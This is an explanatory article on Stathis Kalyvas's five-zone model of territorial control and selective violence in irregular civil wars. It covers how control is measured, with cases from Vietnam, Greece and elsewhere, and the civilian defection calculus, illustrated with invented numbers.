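# The five-zone model of territorial control and selective violence in irregular war

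## Irregular war and the problem of telling friend from enemy

The five-zone model is meant to explain which side civilians help in civil wars without front lines, and where armed groups single out individual civilians to kill. Stathis Kalyvas set it out in full in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), and other political scientists have been testing and amending it since. Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones, ranging from total government control to total rebel control.

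Kalyvas (2006, ch. 1, *Concepts*) defines civil war broadly, as armed combat inside a recognised sovereign entity between parties who were subject to a common authority when the fighting began. This includes most revolutions, anticolonial risings and resistance movements against foreign occupiers, but not riots or ordinary crime, which leave the state's monopoly of force more or less intact. The incumbent is the side that holds or claims the existing state, and an occupying army counts as one. The insurgent is the side that challenges the incumbent, and "armed actor" refers to either side.

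### War without a front line

In a conventional war, a front line separates the territory held by the two sides. Soldiers know roughly where the enemy is, and civilians well behind the line have little chance to help the other army, even if they want to.

Irregular war has no front line separating the two sides. Territorial control forms a patchwork, and Kalyvas notes in *A Theory of Irregular War I* (2006), the book's chapter on collaboration, that the patchwork looks messier on more detailed maps. In northern Morazán, in El Salvador, some villages belonged to the government, some to the guerrillas, some to neither and some to both. In parts of the German-occupied Soviet Union, a garrison nominally held a district while partisans raided it and took reprisals at night.

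Two situations hide inside that patchwork. Sovereignty is *segmented* when each side fully rules its own part of the country, and *fragmented* when both sides have limited rule over the same part. Most of the theory concerns the fragmented places. There a farmer can reach both armed actors, and both can reach the farmer. (The five zones are a finer version of this division.)

### The identification problem

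Insurgents dress like civilians and live among them, as do each side's spies and helpers, so they are hard to tell from civilians. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. A Pakistani officer who served in Bangladesh complained that a rebel with a sten gun under his arm could throw it into a field and start working like any other farmer. An American officer on patrol in an Afghan village roughly estimated to a reporter that "two out of 10 people here hate you and want to kill you," and the patrol had to work out which ones.

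Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that American and allied forces ran nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968, and that fewer than 1 percent of them made contact with the insurgents. He also cites similar monthly counts from 1964. In one month, 59,996 minor operations produced 451 contacts, or about one in 133. These figures probably measure something broader than the identification problem, since some patrols must have found nobody because the guerrillas were deep in the jungle, and not because the patrol failed to recognize them among civilians. Still, the figures strongly suggest that a shortage of firepower was not the incumbents' main difficulty.

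Heavy spending did not solve the problem either. In 1993 MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, revealed that it spent 44 percent of its budget on countering the Irish Republican Army (IRA). MI5's total budget was undisclosed but ran to many hundreds of millions of pounds. The IRA had around six hundred fighters and an estimated budget of five million pounds.

Incumbents suffer most from the identification problem, since the weaker side hides. But insurgents face it too, because the people they hide among can inform on them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more members to betrayal from within than to German action. By 1983, the Communist government of Afghanistan had placed 1,300 agents inside insurgent units. Fear of informers can do as much damage as informers themselves. In the Philippines, the Communist New People's Army killed hundreds of its own members and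 supporters in a purge between 1986 and 1988.

Telling friend from enemy is difficult in irregular war because fighters pass as civilians and their neighbours, who usually know who they are, refuse to identify them out of sympathy, fear or both. The neighbours' silence matters more for the theory, since the disguise would give fighters little protection if their neighbours talked. Civilians therefore hold the information that an armed actor needs most, and much of the model concerns the conditions under which they share it.

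In some ethnic wars, a name or an accent is enough to tell friend from enemy. But once one side starts recruiting among the other's people, ethnicity stops predicting what a person will do. During the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya, the British armed a Home Guard of Kikuyu, the ethnic group the rebels came from. It grew to 20,000 men, and together with the Kikuyu Tribal Police it was responsible for 42 percent of Mau Mau deaths, according to a British account that Kalyvas quotes.

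### What "support" means

Almost everyone who writes about guerrilla war agrees that popular support decides it, but they tend to use "support" in two different senses. It can mean an attitude, which covers what people believe and whom they want to win, or it can mean behaviour, such as paying one side's taxes, hiding its men or keeping quiet about an ambush.

The village of Hiep Hoa in South Vietnam shows how much people's behaviour can differ from their preferences. In an account by the American officer Stuart Herrington that Kalyvas reproduces, a rice farmer there might sit through an antigovernment rally at midnight and play the outraged peasant while a Communist organiser watched. The next morning, the same farmer would send his children to the new government school and go to vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The village Vietcong, the Communist insurgents, would report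 that 90 percent of villagers had actively thrown their support to the revolution. The village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all of them for anti-Communist candidates. Herrington was describing a typical farmer, not presenting survey results, but both reports could be accurate counts of what people did, even though they cannot both be right about what people wanted.

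Other ways of inferring people's attitudes also have problems. One common method is to assume that people who rebelled must have hated the government, but Kalyvas objects that many people join a rebellion because of violence that started after the war did. Private letters seem more promising. The Vichy authorities in wartime France opened 4,352 letters written in December 1943 that mentioned acts of "terrorism" in the Montpellier region, and found 3,976 hostile to the resistance and 142 sympathetic. This surprised observers who had assumed the region supported the resistance. But the letters are weaker evidence than they appear, because people who suspect that a censor is reading their mail have every reason to express hostility to the resistance.

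Partisans can also interpret the ambiguity in their own side's favor. Friends of the rebels see help for the rebels as sincere and help for the government as coerced, and friends of the government do the reverse. Kalyvas proposes that, instead of guessing at motives, we assume only that a small minority is firmly committed while most people shift with circumstances and try to survive. There is decent evidence that the committed minority is small. One comparison of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 found that strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7 percent of the population. But this pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the parts of El Salvador that the political scientist Elisabeth Wood studied, about a third of the peasants who had stayed supported the insurgents.

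### The basic terms

*Collaboration* here means anything a civilian does that helps an armed actor, whatever the motive, and the term implies no blame. *Defection* is collaboration with an armed actor's rival, so giving rice to the guerrillas is collaboration from their point of view and defection from the government's. Kalyvas distinguishes defection from noncompliance, such as dodging taxes or running away, although armed actors often punish the two alike. Defection can be open, as when a whole village forms a militia for the other side, or secret, in which case very few people can do great harm. In hamlets under government control, the Vietcong were content with one or two secret collaborators.

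*Denunciation* is a form of collaboration in which someone names a particular person to an armed actor as a defector, truly or falsely. A villager who tells the soldiers that guerrillas crossed the river last night has collaborated but has not denounced anyone. If the villager adds that the miller fed the guerrillas, that is a denunciation, and the soldiers may kill the miller for it.

The model covers the deliberate killing of civilians, and Kalyvas counts as a civilian anyone who is not a full-time member of an armed group. It applies where at least one side wants to govern the people it targets. A rough test is whether those people can save themselves by surrendering, which excludes genocide. Where surrender can save them, killing some people serves to threaten those still alive. For example, counterrevolutionary rebels in western France in the 1790s left the mutilated bodies of informers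 near republican towns, each with a tag around the neck naming the informer and the people the killing avenged.

Violence is *selective* when the armed actor picks a person for what it believes that person did, and *indiscriminate* when it picks people for where they live or what group they belong to. German patrols in occupied Athens, for example, more than once responded to a soldier's death by arresting and shooting the first fifty people who came down the street. The distinction depends on how the killers choose their victims, not on how many they kill or whether they choose accurately. If soldiers shoot the miller because a jealous neighbour lied about him, the killing is still selective.

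The difference between selective and indiscriminate violence matters for practical as well as moral reasons. A threat deters only if obedience brings safety. When soldiers shoot whoever is in the street, people who obey are in as much danger as people who don't, and the other side's protection becomes more attractive. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, argued that indiscriminate violence backfires under quite common conditions. An armed actor therefore wants to kill selectively, or at least appear to, so it needs the names of those who disobey.

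### Where the theory came from, and what it was against

Kalyvas developed the theory over roughly seven years. In *Wanton and Senseless?*, Kalyvas (1999) argued that the massacres of civilians in Algeria were part of a rational strategy by rebels to maximise civilian support under tight constraints. The press was describing the killings as random violence by Islamist fanatics. He outlined the general theory in Spanish in early 2001, in *Esbozo de una teoría de la violencia en medio de la guerra civil*. The 2006 book added a formal model and a detailed study of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the Greek Civil War of the 1940s.

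Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, traces the approach to Donald Greer, who in 1935 mapped the executions of the French Revolutionary Terror. Greer found them concentrated in Paris, near the frontiers and in regions in revolt, and concluded that the Terror was a weapon against opponents more than an outburst of ideology. He did not adjust for each region's population, which is a weakness, but his method of studying where people died remained in use.

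Most writers on civil war did not ask that question. In an article on "urban bias" (2004), Kalyvas attributed this partly to geography, since intellectuals in cities write most of the accounts of wars fought mainly by peasants in the countryside. A writer can easily call a killing in a distant village senseless without knowing about the patrol, the quarrel and the denunciation that came before it.

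The first view Kalyvas opposed is that such violence is a kind of madness. The novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, running for president of Peru, called the murder of a local campaign leader an example of the irrationality of terrorism. But in the same passage he explained that the killers meant to terrify people who believed in elections, which, as Kalyvas points out, is a purpose. Kalyvas does not deny that individual killers may be sadists, drunk or out for revenge, but argues that such motives alone are unlikely to sustain large-scale killing for years, and that commanders can put them to use. This seems right, though it leaves open how much of the violence in a given war the commanders direct.

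Another view is that the killing expresses ethnic or ideological hatreds from before the war. Kalyvas replied in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* (2003) that the violence may have private as well as political motives, and that local quarrels need not match the issues over which the war is fought. In Guatemala, more than half of the army's killings took place in municipalities where Maya made up 80 to 90 percent of the population, which the researcher Timothy Gulden took as evidence of genocide. Kalyvas answers that those municipalities were also remote and rural, which is where guerrillas operate. Research by the anthropologist David Stoll helps to separate the two explanations. He found that the army hit hardest where guerrillas were trying to organise, and less hard where indigenous organisations were strong but guerrillas were few. This is good evidence about where the army struck,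 but it does not show that soldiers who arrived for strategic reasons felt no hatred, or that hatred played no part in how many people they killed.

The last view, and the most natural, is that violence is worst where control is most evenly contested. Hannah Arendt had linked violence to moments when power is in jeopardy. Theorists of the "security dilemma" argue similarly that when two sides are equally exposed, each reads the other's defensive moves as preparation for attack and is tempted to strike first. Kalyvas began from a related idea, that armed actors turn brutal when they feel vulnerable, but predicted the opposite for the most evenly contested places. Guy Lancaster, reviewing the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, singled this out as its surprising result. This prediction also puts the theory most at risk, because anyone with good data on territorial control and deaths can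 test it.

In the five-zone model, civilians mostly collaborate with whichever armed actor controls the place where they live, whatever they privately think of it. To kill selectively, that actor generally needs civilians to denounce defectors, and they do so only where it is strong enough to protect them from the other side's revenge. Selective killing therefore peaks where one side is dominant but lacks complete control. It is rare under total control, because few people defect, and at parity, because many defect but hardly anyone dares to denounce them.

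## The five zones and how control is measured

To test the prediction that selective killing peaks under strong but incomplete control, a researcher must first determine how much control each side had over each village. Kalyvas defines control as the extent to which an armed actor can establish exclusive rule over a place. This depends on what the actor can do there, regardless of residents' opinions of it, so the evidence has to come from observations such as patrols, tax collection and where the mayor spends the night.

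### From two kinds of sovereignty to five zones

Where sovereignty is segmented, each side fully controls its own ground, and *A Theory of Irregular War I* gives observable signs of that control. The incumbent controls a place if its troops and administrators can move around it safely day and night. The insurgent controls a place if it keeps government forces out day and night and the government cannot collect taxes or draft young men there.

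Fragmented sovereignty lies between these extremes. In colonial Malaya, the guerrillas were secure in the jungle and the government was secure in the towns, but neither could keep the other out of the villages, roads and rubber plantations in between. Kalyvas divides this middle ground into three zones, making five in all.

| Zone | Control | Signs on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total incumbent | Soldiers and officials move safely day and night; insurgents have no access |
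| 2 | Dominant incumbent | The government polices, taxes and drafts; insurgents make occasional night visits and have a few secret helpers |
| 3 | Parity | Officials work in the village by day and sleep in a garrison; insurgents come most nights; both sides tax |
| 4 | Dominant insurgent | Insurgents tax and recruit openly; government troops sometimes arrive in force, then leave |
| 5 | Total insurgent | Government troops and officials cannot operate there day or night |

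The signs for zones 1 and 5 follow Kalyvas's definitions. His model defines zones 2 to 4 only by which side has the upper hand, so the signs for them are illustrative. Where people sleep is an especially useful sign, because they rarely sleep where they expect to be killed. In Long An province, during Vietnam's war against the French, peasants could see at nightfall that the Communist-led Vietminh slept among the people, while the village councils slept with the soldiers in the outposts.

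A single scale from 1 to 5 works only if one side's loss of control is the other side's gain. Kalyvas assumes that when one armed actor abandons a place, its rival moves in. But he quotes a study of the German-occupied Soviet Union that also describes districts where neither side had enough men to command steady obedience. These would probably fall in zone 3, along with districts that a garrison held in name and partisans raided. Yet villagers in the raided districts have two dangerous rulers, while those in the others have hardly any.

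### Terrain, roads and garrisons

Kalyvas argues that control depends mainly on military effectiveness, which often depends on geography. An armed actor can make credible threats only where it can keep armed people. In a town, a small force can enforce a curfew and meet informers regularly without drawing attention. To watch hundreds of scattered hamlets, the same force has to split into detachments that guerrillas can ambush. Roads and nearby garrisons help because they let soldiers visit often and reinforcements arrive quickly.

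Incumbents rarely have enough soldiers to overcome these difficulties. In one area of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men to secure more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, and only 300 of those men were on active operations against the partisans. An army with so few men has to choose what to hold, usually the towns and the roads between them.

The most persuasive evidence comes from places where geography favoured one side and political loyalties favoured the other. In the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, the right tended to do better in the mountains in elections before and after the war, while the left and centre-left did better in the plains and towns. During the war, the pattern reversed. In Nicaragua, the Sandinistas based themselves in the mountains as rebels in the 1970s. Once in government, they held the towns, and the contra rebels operated in the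 mountains, including many areas that had once supported the Sandinistas. The Nicaraguan case is close to a natural experiment, though Sandinista policies in office may also have reduced their support in the mountains.

Other evidence is indirect. In part of northern Greece, a village's distance from the incumbent army's main base almost perfectly predicted the share of local men who joined the Communist-led resistance, while the Communist vote in 1936 predicted it poorly. But joining is collaboration, which the theory treats as a result of control. The finding therefore supports the full sequence from distance to control to collaboration, but doesn't separately test whether distance predicts control.

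Guerrillas also benefit from geography other than mountains. The rice fields of the Mekong Delta and the hedgerows of western France hid them well. In Mozambique, the RENAMO rebels put bases near the boundaries between administrative districts, where local officials could treat the bases as another district's responsibility.

Cities that an incumbent does not control are harder for the argument to explain. The United States failed to pacify several Iraqi cities between 2003 and 2005, which Kalyvas attributes to a shortage of troops. He is probably right, since American commanders said much the same. But if a shortage of troops can explain every exception, the claim about geography becomes difficult to disprove. It is safer to treat terrain and distance as good predictors of control than as measures of it.

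### What a measure of control has to leave out

The theory's two main claims about control are that civilians collaborate with whoever has it and that selective killing varies with the level of control. Researchers can't test the first claim if they infer control from loyalty, or the second if they infer it from violence, because the claim would then be true by definition.

Suppose someone assigns twenty killings to a hundred villages by lottery, at most one per village. A researcher who does not know about the lottery labels the twenty villages with a killing "evenly contested" and the other eighty "controlled". Every killing falls in an evenly contested village, which looks like perfect support for the view that violence is worst where neither side has the advantage. If the researcher had instead labelled the twenty villages "dominant but incomplete control", the same killings would have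 looked like perfect support for Kalyvas.

Attacks are also an ambiguous sign of control. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) point out in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* that a lack of insurgent violence in an area is consistent with complete control by either side. Insurgents don't need to attack where they have full control, and they can't get in where the government has it. Zones 1 and 5 would therefore look the same on a map that showed only attacks.

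Some of the usual signs of control also overlap with the outcome that control is meant to explain. Paying taxes, for example, is a form of collaboration, so a coder who relies heavily on tax receipts is partly measuring collaboration. Where troops are located and where officials sleep are better signs in this respect.

### The Greek villages

Kalyvas reconstructed the war in the Argolid village by village from interviews, judicial archives and secondary sources. *Appendix B* of the 2006 book explains what counted as a village. The two counties he studied had two towns and fifty-eight communes, nineteen of which contained more than one settlement. He left out two communes at the eastern edge that had closer ties to a neighbouring county. He generally counted a hamlet without its own administration as a village if it had more than 200 residents. He made a few exceptions, such as Amigdalitsa,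 a smaller hamlet that he included because it was distant and politically fairly independent. He ended up with sixty-one villages.

Measuring control over large areas can make segmented sovereignty look fragmented. If the government fully controls a district's market town and the rebels fully control its hills, the district's average rating would be "contested", even though nobody there lives under both sides at once. If many people were killed in the town, the district would appear to show heavy killing at parity. Coding each village separately largely avoids this mistake.

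Interviews and court records tend to cover control and killing together, which can bias the measure of control. A villager who remembers the guerrillas shooting a neighbour may also remember them as stronger than they were that month. The best protection is to classify the zone using facts that don't depend on the shooting, such as the date a garrison arrived.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

During the Vietnam War, the United States regularly surveyed and rated villages and hamlets across South Vietnam through its Hamlet Evaluation System. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) later used these ratings to study violence against civilians.

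An American officer ranked major or above lived in the district with a small staff and filled in the questionnaires, some monthly and others quarterly. Kocher and colleagues compare the job to that of a sheriff in a small American county who has to identify the dangerous neighbourhoods. South Vietnam had 261 districts, and the median district had 36 hamlets. A computer combined the answers into indices for particular subjects, combined those into broader indices, and then produced a single pacification rating.

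Commanders knew the overall ratings as letters, from A for the most secure hamlets down to E, with a separate V for hamlets under Viet Cong control. These letters correspond only loosely to the five zones, even if A is matched to zone 1, B to zone 2 and so on, with E and V together as zone 5. American officials usually counted A, B and C hamlets together as secure, so a C did not mean parity. The overall rating also covered more than control. *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (Dell and Querubin 2016) describes a version that drew on 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, so poverty could lower a hamlet's score. The paper's scores run from 1 for "very insecure" to 5 for "very secure", the reverse of the zone numbers.

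Kocher and colleagues avoided the overall rating. They used a narrower index of the presence and activity of Viet Cong military units near each hamlet, and labelled its five levels from "fully government controlled" to "fully insurgent controlled". Their data for July 1969 cover 10,075 hamlets:

| Zone | Hamlets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,103 | 11% |
| 2 | 2,865 | 28% |
| 3 | 3,161 | 31% |
| 4 | 2,237 | 22% |
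| 5 | 709 | 7% |

About 82 percent of hamlets were in the three middle zones, so fragmented sovereignty was normal in rural Vietnam that summer, at least as American advisers saw it. Only about 57 percent of hamlets were still in the same category that December, although some of the changes were probably rating errors.

Critics have attacked the system since the war itself, mainly for overstating American progress. Kocher and colleagues reply that they compare hamlets with one another and draw no conclusions from the absolute level of control. They add that a different agency collected the bombing data, and that officials had little reason to fabricate evidence that bombing helped the Viet Cong. This seems a good defence of the bombing study, but it works less well for a test of the five-zone model, which makes different predictions for zones 2 and 3. If optimistic advisers rated evenly contested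 hamlets as moderately government-controlled, the predicted peak and lull in violence would be harder to tell apart.

The narrower index also includes enemy military activity, so it still partly measures violence. Kocher and colleagues repeated their main statistical tests with a political index and with a single question about the state of the Viet Cong's organisation, and the results held. Those two measures are better starting points for studying killings.

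### Coding an invented village

A *Data Appendix* to Dell and Querubin's research lists many of the survey's questions and permitted answers. These are specific enough to code an imaginary village, Vrysi, which has 400 inhabitants and is an hour's walk from a government garrison. A coder first chooses the unit and the dates, in this case the whole village, once in March and once in November, and then collects the answers.

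| Question | March | November |
|---|---|---|
| Is the government's village chief present? | Only by day | Irregularly |
| How often are police present? | Regularly by day | Less than once a month |
| Does the government enforce the law by day? | Adequately | Marginally |
| Does it enforce the law after dark? | Marginally | No |
| Does the government collect taxes? | Systematically | Sporadically |
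| Do insurgents tax goods going in and out? | Sporadically | Regularly |
| Were armed insurgents in the village this month? | Once | Frequently |
| How active is the insurgents' organisation? | Sporadic, covert | Regular, open, not firmly established |

The coder first rules out the two extremes. In March, Vrysi is not in zone 1, because the chief leaves at dusk and armed insurgents have got in. It is not in zone 5 either, because police and tax collectors work there. The chief's absence at night suggests parity, but the government has the advantage in policing and taxes, and the insurgents appeared only once. The coder therefore chooses zone 2 and records the chief's absence as a reason for doubt.

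By November, rain has washed out the road and the patrols have mostly stopped. The insurgents now come often and tax regularly, so Vrysi is well past parity. The coder chooses zone 4 rather than zone 5 because officials still turn up occasionally and the insurgents do not yet have unchallenged authority.

The coder also knows that soldiers shot two villagers in March after a denunciation, and that two-thirds of Vrysi voted for the left before the war. Neither fact should affect the codes. A second coder who has never heard about the shootings should be able to assign the same zones from the same answers. If the two coders disagree about March, the researcher can rerun the analysis with Vrysi in zone 3 and see whether the result changes.

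### Later ratings and estimates from event data

Few wars have data comparable to the Vietnamese questionnaires. In Afghanistan, the NATO-led mission rated districts on a five-level scale, from government control through "contested" to insurgent control. *Satellite and Mobile Phone Data Reveal How Violence Affects Seasonal Migration* (2025) uses the ratings published in 2018, but cites reports that such military assessments severely understated insurgent control.

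Part of the trouble was that raters could see some forms of control more easily than others. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, coloured maps favoured the government because it was more visible in cities, yet Taliban courts operated a short drive from Kabul's embassy district. In *Rethinking "Control" in civil wars*, Staniland (2022) highlights a related argument by Ibraheem Bahiss, Ashley Jackson and colleagues that territorial markers often mislead because armed groups can control people without holding ground. A coder who looked only for garrisons might put a Kabul neighbourhood in zone 1 while its residents took their disputes to a Taliban judge. This is a fair objection to counting soldiers, but it is less damaging to the zones themselves, since a coder can also ask whose courts people use.

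Researchers who lack ratings often use event data, which are databases of reported battles, attacks and other incidents. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) has distinguished battles that left control unchanged from battles in which a non-state group took a place or the government regained it, according to the definitions reproduced in *Emergent regularities and scaling in armed conflict data* (2019). A researcher with a starting map can update it after each transfer. *STcubeOperator* (2026) applies software for exploring such data to about 180,000 events from the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and February 2025, and identifies the Donbas, Kharkiv, Kherson and Kursk as regions where territory changed hands.

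That approach suits a war with front lines. But Vrysi went from zone 2 to zone 4 without a battle, because a road washed out and the patrols stopped. Some researchers therefore add other information. *A hybrid approach to modeling territorial control* (2016) combines violent events with terrain, population and travel times to estimate which areas each side directly controlled in African civil wars. Sigrid Weber combined manual coding with machine learning to produce monthly data on territorial control in Iraq.

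Anders, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Territorial Control in Civil Wars Using Hidden Markov Models*, proposed estimating control, which nobody observes directly, from the tactics that rebels choose. Anders (2020), in *Territorial control in civil wars*, developed the idea into a measure for wars between a strong state and weaker rebels. The reasoning is that rebels who hold little ground rely more on terrorism, while rebels who hold more can mount conventional attacks.

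A hidden Markov model combines last month's estimate with this month's evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 20 percent chance last month that rebels were strong in some area, and a 10 percent chance that they have since switched from strong to weak or from weak to strong. Before considering this month's evidence, the chance that they are strong is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent. Then the rebels launch a conventional attack. If strong rebels do this in 60 percent of months and weak rebels in 10 percent, the chance rises to (0.26 × 0.6) / (0.26 × 0.6 + 0.74 × 0.1), or about 68 percent.

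The method can cover many countries at a level of detail that would take years of interviews to match. But in this example, one attack raised the estimate of control by more than 40 points. That may be harmless in a study of where governments build schools, but in a test of whether control explains violence, some of the same violence would be used to measure both control and the outcome. Excluding the killings under study from the estimate of control would only partly solve this, because the same campaign often produces both those killings and the attacks that remain in the data.

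## Why civilians side with whoever controls the place

In the theory chapters that begin with *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas proposes that the more control an armed actor has over a place, the higher the rate of collaboration with that actor and the lower the rate of defection to its rival. He calls this Proposition 1. The invented village of Vrysi, for example, passed from dominant government control to dominant insurgent control between March and November. Kalyvas would expect more of its residents to be helping the insurgents by November, even if none of them had changed their minds about the war.

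Support can also help an armed actor win control, and Kalyvas accepts that the two reinforce each other. But he claims that control increasingly outweighs people's prewar loyalties as a war goes on.

### Survival first

The proposition builds on Kalyvas's assumption that most civilians put survival first and only a small minority is firmly committed. He cites the comparison of seven insurgencies and Mark Lichbach's "five percent rule", under which about one person in twenty is an active and militant supporter. In Lebanon, close to 3 percent of the population belonged to a militia at any point in fifteen years of war, and less than 20 percent actively supported any faction.

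These figures measure activity, so they could be the same whether people were indifferent or had strong views but were too frightened to act on them. Proposition 1 should hold in either case, so Kalyvas doesn't need to know which is true.

Villagers in Valdemora, Spain, put survival first when the front was nearby early in the Spanish Civil War. Troops from both sides camped in the hills and demanded food, and the mayor collected an equal amount from every family and sent it to them. Soldiers killed several people in the area who refused such demands, and the villagers later told the anthropologist Susan Freeman that those people had wasted their lives.

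People may even take up arms for their own safety. Jankowski studied judicial records of Frenchmen in the Milice, a militia that worked with the German occupiers, and found that between a quarter and a third had joined to escape forced labour in Germany. He estimated that about 5 percent had joined because they believed in its cause. That figure is probably too low, since men explaining themselves to a court had good reason to play down such beliefs. Young men avoiding the labour draft were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in cities and the resistance if they lived in the countryside.

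Kalyvas also argues that fear becomes stronger relative to other motives as a war continues. Fighting ruins the local economy, which leaves armed actors with fewer goods to hand out, while violence still takes few resources. In the Mekong Delta, wealthier peasants fled and left land for the Viet Cong to redistribute, but the insecurity that had driven them out also made the land dangerous and unprofitable to farm.

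### Villages that changed sides

Much of Kalyvas's evidence for Proposition 1 is anecdotal, as he says himself. It includes comparisons between places and accounts of the same place before and after control changed.

During the American Revolution, according to the historian John Shy, loyalism flourished wherever the British and their allies could arrive in force, such as along the coast and in the Hudson valley. Where these forces rarely appeared, loyalists mostly ran away, kept quiet or even served in the rebel armies.

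Roger Dupuy made a more systematic comparison in western France, using a July 1795 list in which the republican authorities had assessed the loyalty of villages in Ille-et-Vilaine. He found that the local military balance and a village's location predicted its allegiance better than the preferences its people had expressed between 1789 and 1792. This is useful evidence, but the officials may have inferred some of the loyalties from their own lack of control. For example, they wrote that patriotism in the commune of Amanlis appeared to have diminished, and noted that its municipality no longer corresponded with them. The letters may have stopped because the people of Amanlis had turned against the republic or because the road had become too dangerous.

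The refugee camps of the Vietnam War offer a better test, because the people in them came under government control while many grew more sympathetic to the Viet Cong. The South Vietnamese government and its American allies forced many peasants out of their villages and into camps on government-held land. Wiesner reviewed surveys of the refugees and found that the removals turned many resentful peasants into Viet Cong sympathisers. The camps also held existing supporters and some Viet Cong organisers. American officials worried about security, but it never became a serious problem in the camps, and most refugees cooperated with the authorities. The Viet Cong sometimes bombed the camps, which suggests that they did not see the refugees as supporters they could draw on.

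Grievances mattered in Mozambique's civil war, but people could act on them only after rebels had broken the government's control. The governments of Mozambique and Tanzania both moved peasants into new villages, and the policy was about equally unpopular in both countries. In Mozambique, thousands of people joined the RENAMO rebels, who let them destroy the new villages, but only after RENAMO was strong enough to keep the army out. In Tanzania, no armed group challenged the state, and the same discontent produced no insurgency.

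Collaboration can also rise without anyone changing sides. Punta Dumalag, in the southern Philippines, was a Communist stronghold where most villagers took part in the insurgency. Anticommunist vigilantes took it over in early 1988. When the writer Gregg Jones visited a few months later, the most committed villagers had fled, and those who remained professed allegiance to the vigilantes. Suppose a village has 100 adults, 40 of whom help the government, and 20 of the government's opponents flee. The rate of collaboration rises from 40 to 50 percent, although everybody still there behaves as before. Proposition 1 is about rates, so it covers this case, but we can't infer from the change how individuals respond to control.

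### Seven paths from control to collaboration

Kalyvas describes seven ways control produces collaboration, of which coercion is the most obvious. An armed actor that holds a village can identify its opponents there. Those opponents then flee, die or switch sides, and most other people comply. In parts of Colombia in the 1940s, Liberal bands killed or drove out the most active Conservatives, and the remaining villagers changed party. Conservative bands did the same in Liberal villages.

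Control also protects people from the rival's revenge. After the Viet Cong eliminated the government's "eyes and ears" in much of Long An province in 1960, far more people joined the Communist Party and its associated groups, because the risk of exposure had fallen. A side that can coerce people can usually protect them too, but an army that only passes through may be able only to coerce them. In occupied Ukraine, German patrols visited some villages so rarely that anyone who helped them had no protection from the partisans once the patrol left.

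When one side rules a place for a long time, collaborating with it can become a habit. Kalyvas calls this "mechanical ascription", a term he takes from Joseba Zulaika's study of the Basque village of Itziar. In many parts of South Vietnam, the Viet Cong had been the effective government for more than twenty years, and joining them was simply what young men did. Their families then tended to support the Viet Cong too. A British officer who served in Malaya remarked that it was no surprise if a mother smuggled food to her son in the jungle, whatever her politics, even though she faced years in prison. This example fits poorly with a theory that puts survival first, because the mother was risking her own safety for her son's.

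People also prefer to be on the winning side, and local control is often the best evidence they have about who is winning. One Afghan fighter said he had joined the Taliban because they were stronger, and was now joining their enemies for the same reason. Similarly, between 10 and 20 percent of Soviet partisans in 1944 had collaborated with the Germans.

Control can also win civilian support through benefits, since an armed actor generally has to control a place before it can provide them there. Sansom found that rents in the Mekong Delta were lower where the Viet Cong had more control, and that peasants near main roads and military posts paid much more. The Viet Cong could not enforce low rents where a landlord could call on soldiers.

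Control also makes direct monitoring possible, which means the armed actor can find defectors through its own records, patrols or surveillance, without waiting for someone to denounce them. A German report of 1942 described how mayors and local policemen registered and screened everyone who arrived in villages recently cleared of partisans. According to the report, this was an effective way to stop new partisan bands from forming nearby.

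Finally, control can affect loyalty through reputation. On the Philippine island of Leyte, guerrillas assumed that the people of Tacloban were pro-Japanese because they lived under a Japanese garrison, and some threatened to kill any Tacloban man they caught. The townspeople came to fear and dislike the guerrillas, so happening to live under the garrison helped create the hostility that the guerrillas had assumed was already there.

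Over time, forced collaboration can become sincere. Lisón-Tolosana studied a small Spanish town that had been deeply divided before the civil war. Nationalist forces took it at the start of the war, killed many of the local Republican leaders and drafted the young men regardless of their families' politics. The number of residents who failed to fulfil their Easter duties, a rough sign of opposition to the Nationalists, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear probably explains most of that fall. But the next generation to hold power was united and Nationalist, which is harder to explain by fear alone.

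Some of these effects should outlast control. If a garrison leaves, it loses its ability to punish, protect and monitor people there, perhaps within days, but habits and reputations can persist for years. Proposition 1 refers only to the current level of control, so it should fit least well in places that have recently changed hands.

### The defection calculus

Kalyvas expresses the choice to defect with three quantities:

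- *i* is what a person gains by defecting, whether in money, revenge or the satisfaction of helping the right side.
- *u* is the cost of capture, which may mean prison, torture or death.
- *p* is the probability of capture, either because the armed actor finds the defector itself or because a neighbour makes a denunciation (a separate choice with its own risks).

A defector escapes capture with probability 1 − *p*. So a person defects only if

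(1 − *p*)*i* > *pu*.

Rearranging this gives a break-even risk of *i*/(*i* + *u*). A person defects if the chance of capture is lower than that and stays loyal if it is higher.

These invented numbers illustrate the pattern Kalyvas describes. Defecting to the insurgents is worth 20 to an ordinary villager, 80 to a committed supporter and 1,000 to a martyr, while the penalty for being caught is 100. The government's chance of catching a defector falls as it loses control.

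| Zone | Chance of capture, *p* | Expected cost, *pu* | Expected gain: ordinary villager | Expected gain: committed supporter | Expected gain: martyr | Who defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 | 2 | 8 | 100 | Martyrs |
| 2 | 40% | 40 | 12 | 48 | 600 | Committed supporters and martyrs |
| 3 | 15% | 15 | 17 | 68 | 850 | All three |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | 19 | 76 | 950 | All three |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 80 | 1,000 | All three |

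In zone 2, for example, an ordinary villager who defects has a 60 percent chance of gaining 20 and a 40 percent chance of losing 100. The expected loss of 40 exceeds the expected gain of 12, so the villager does not defect. In zone 3 the expected gain is 17 and the expected loss is 15, so the villager defects.

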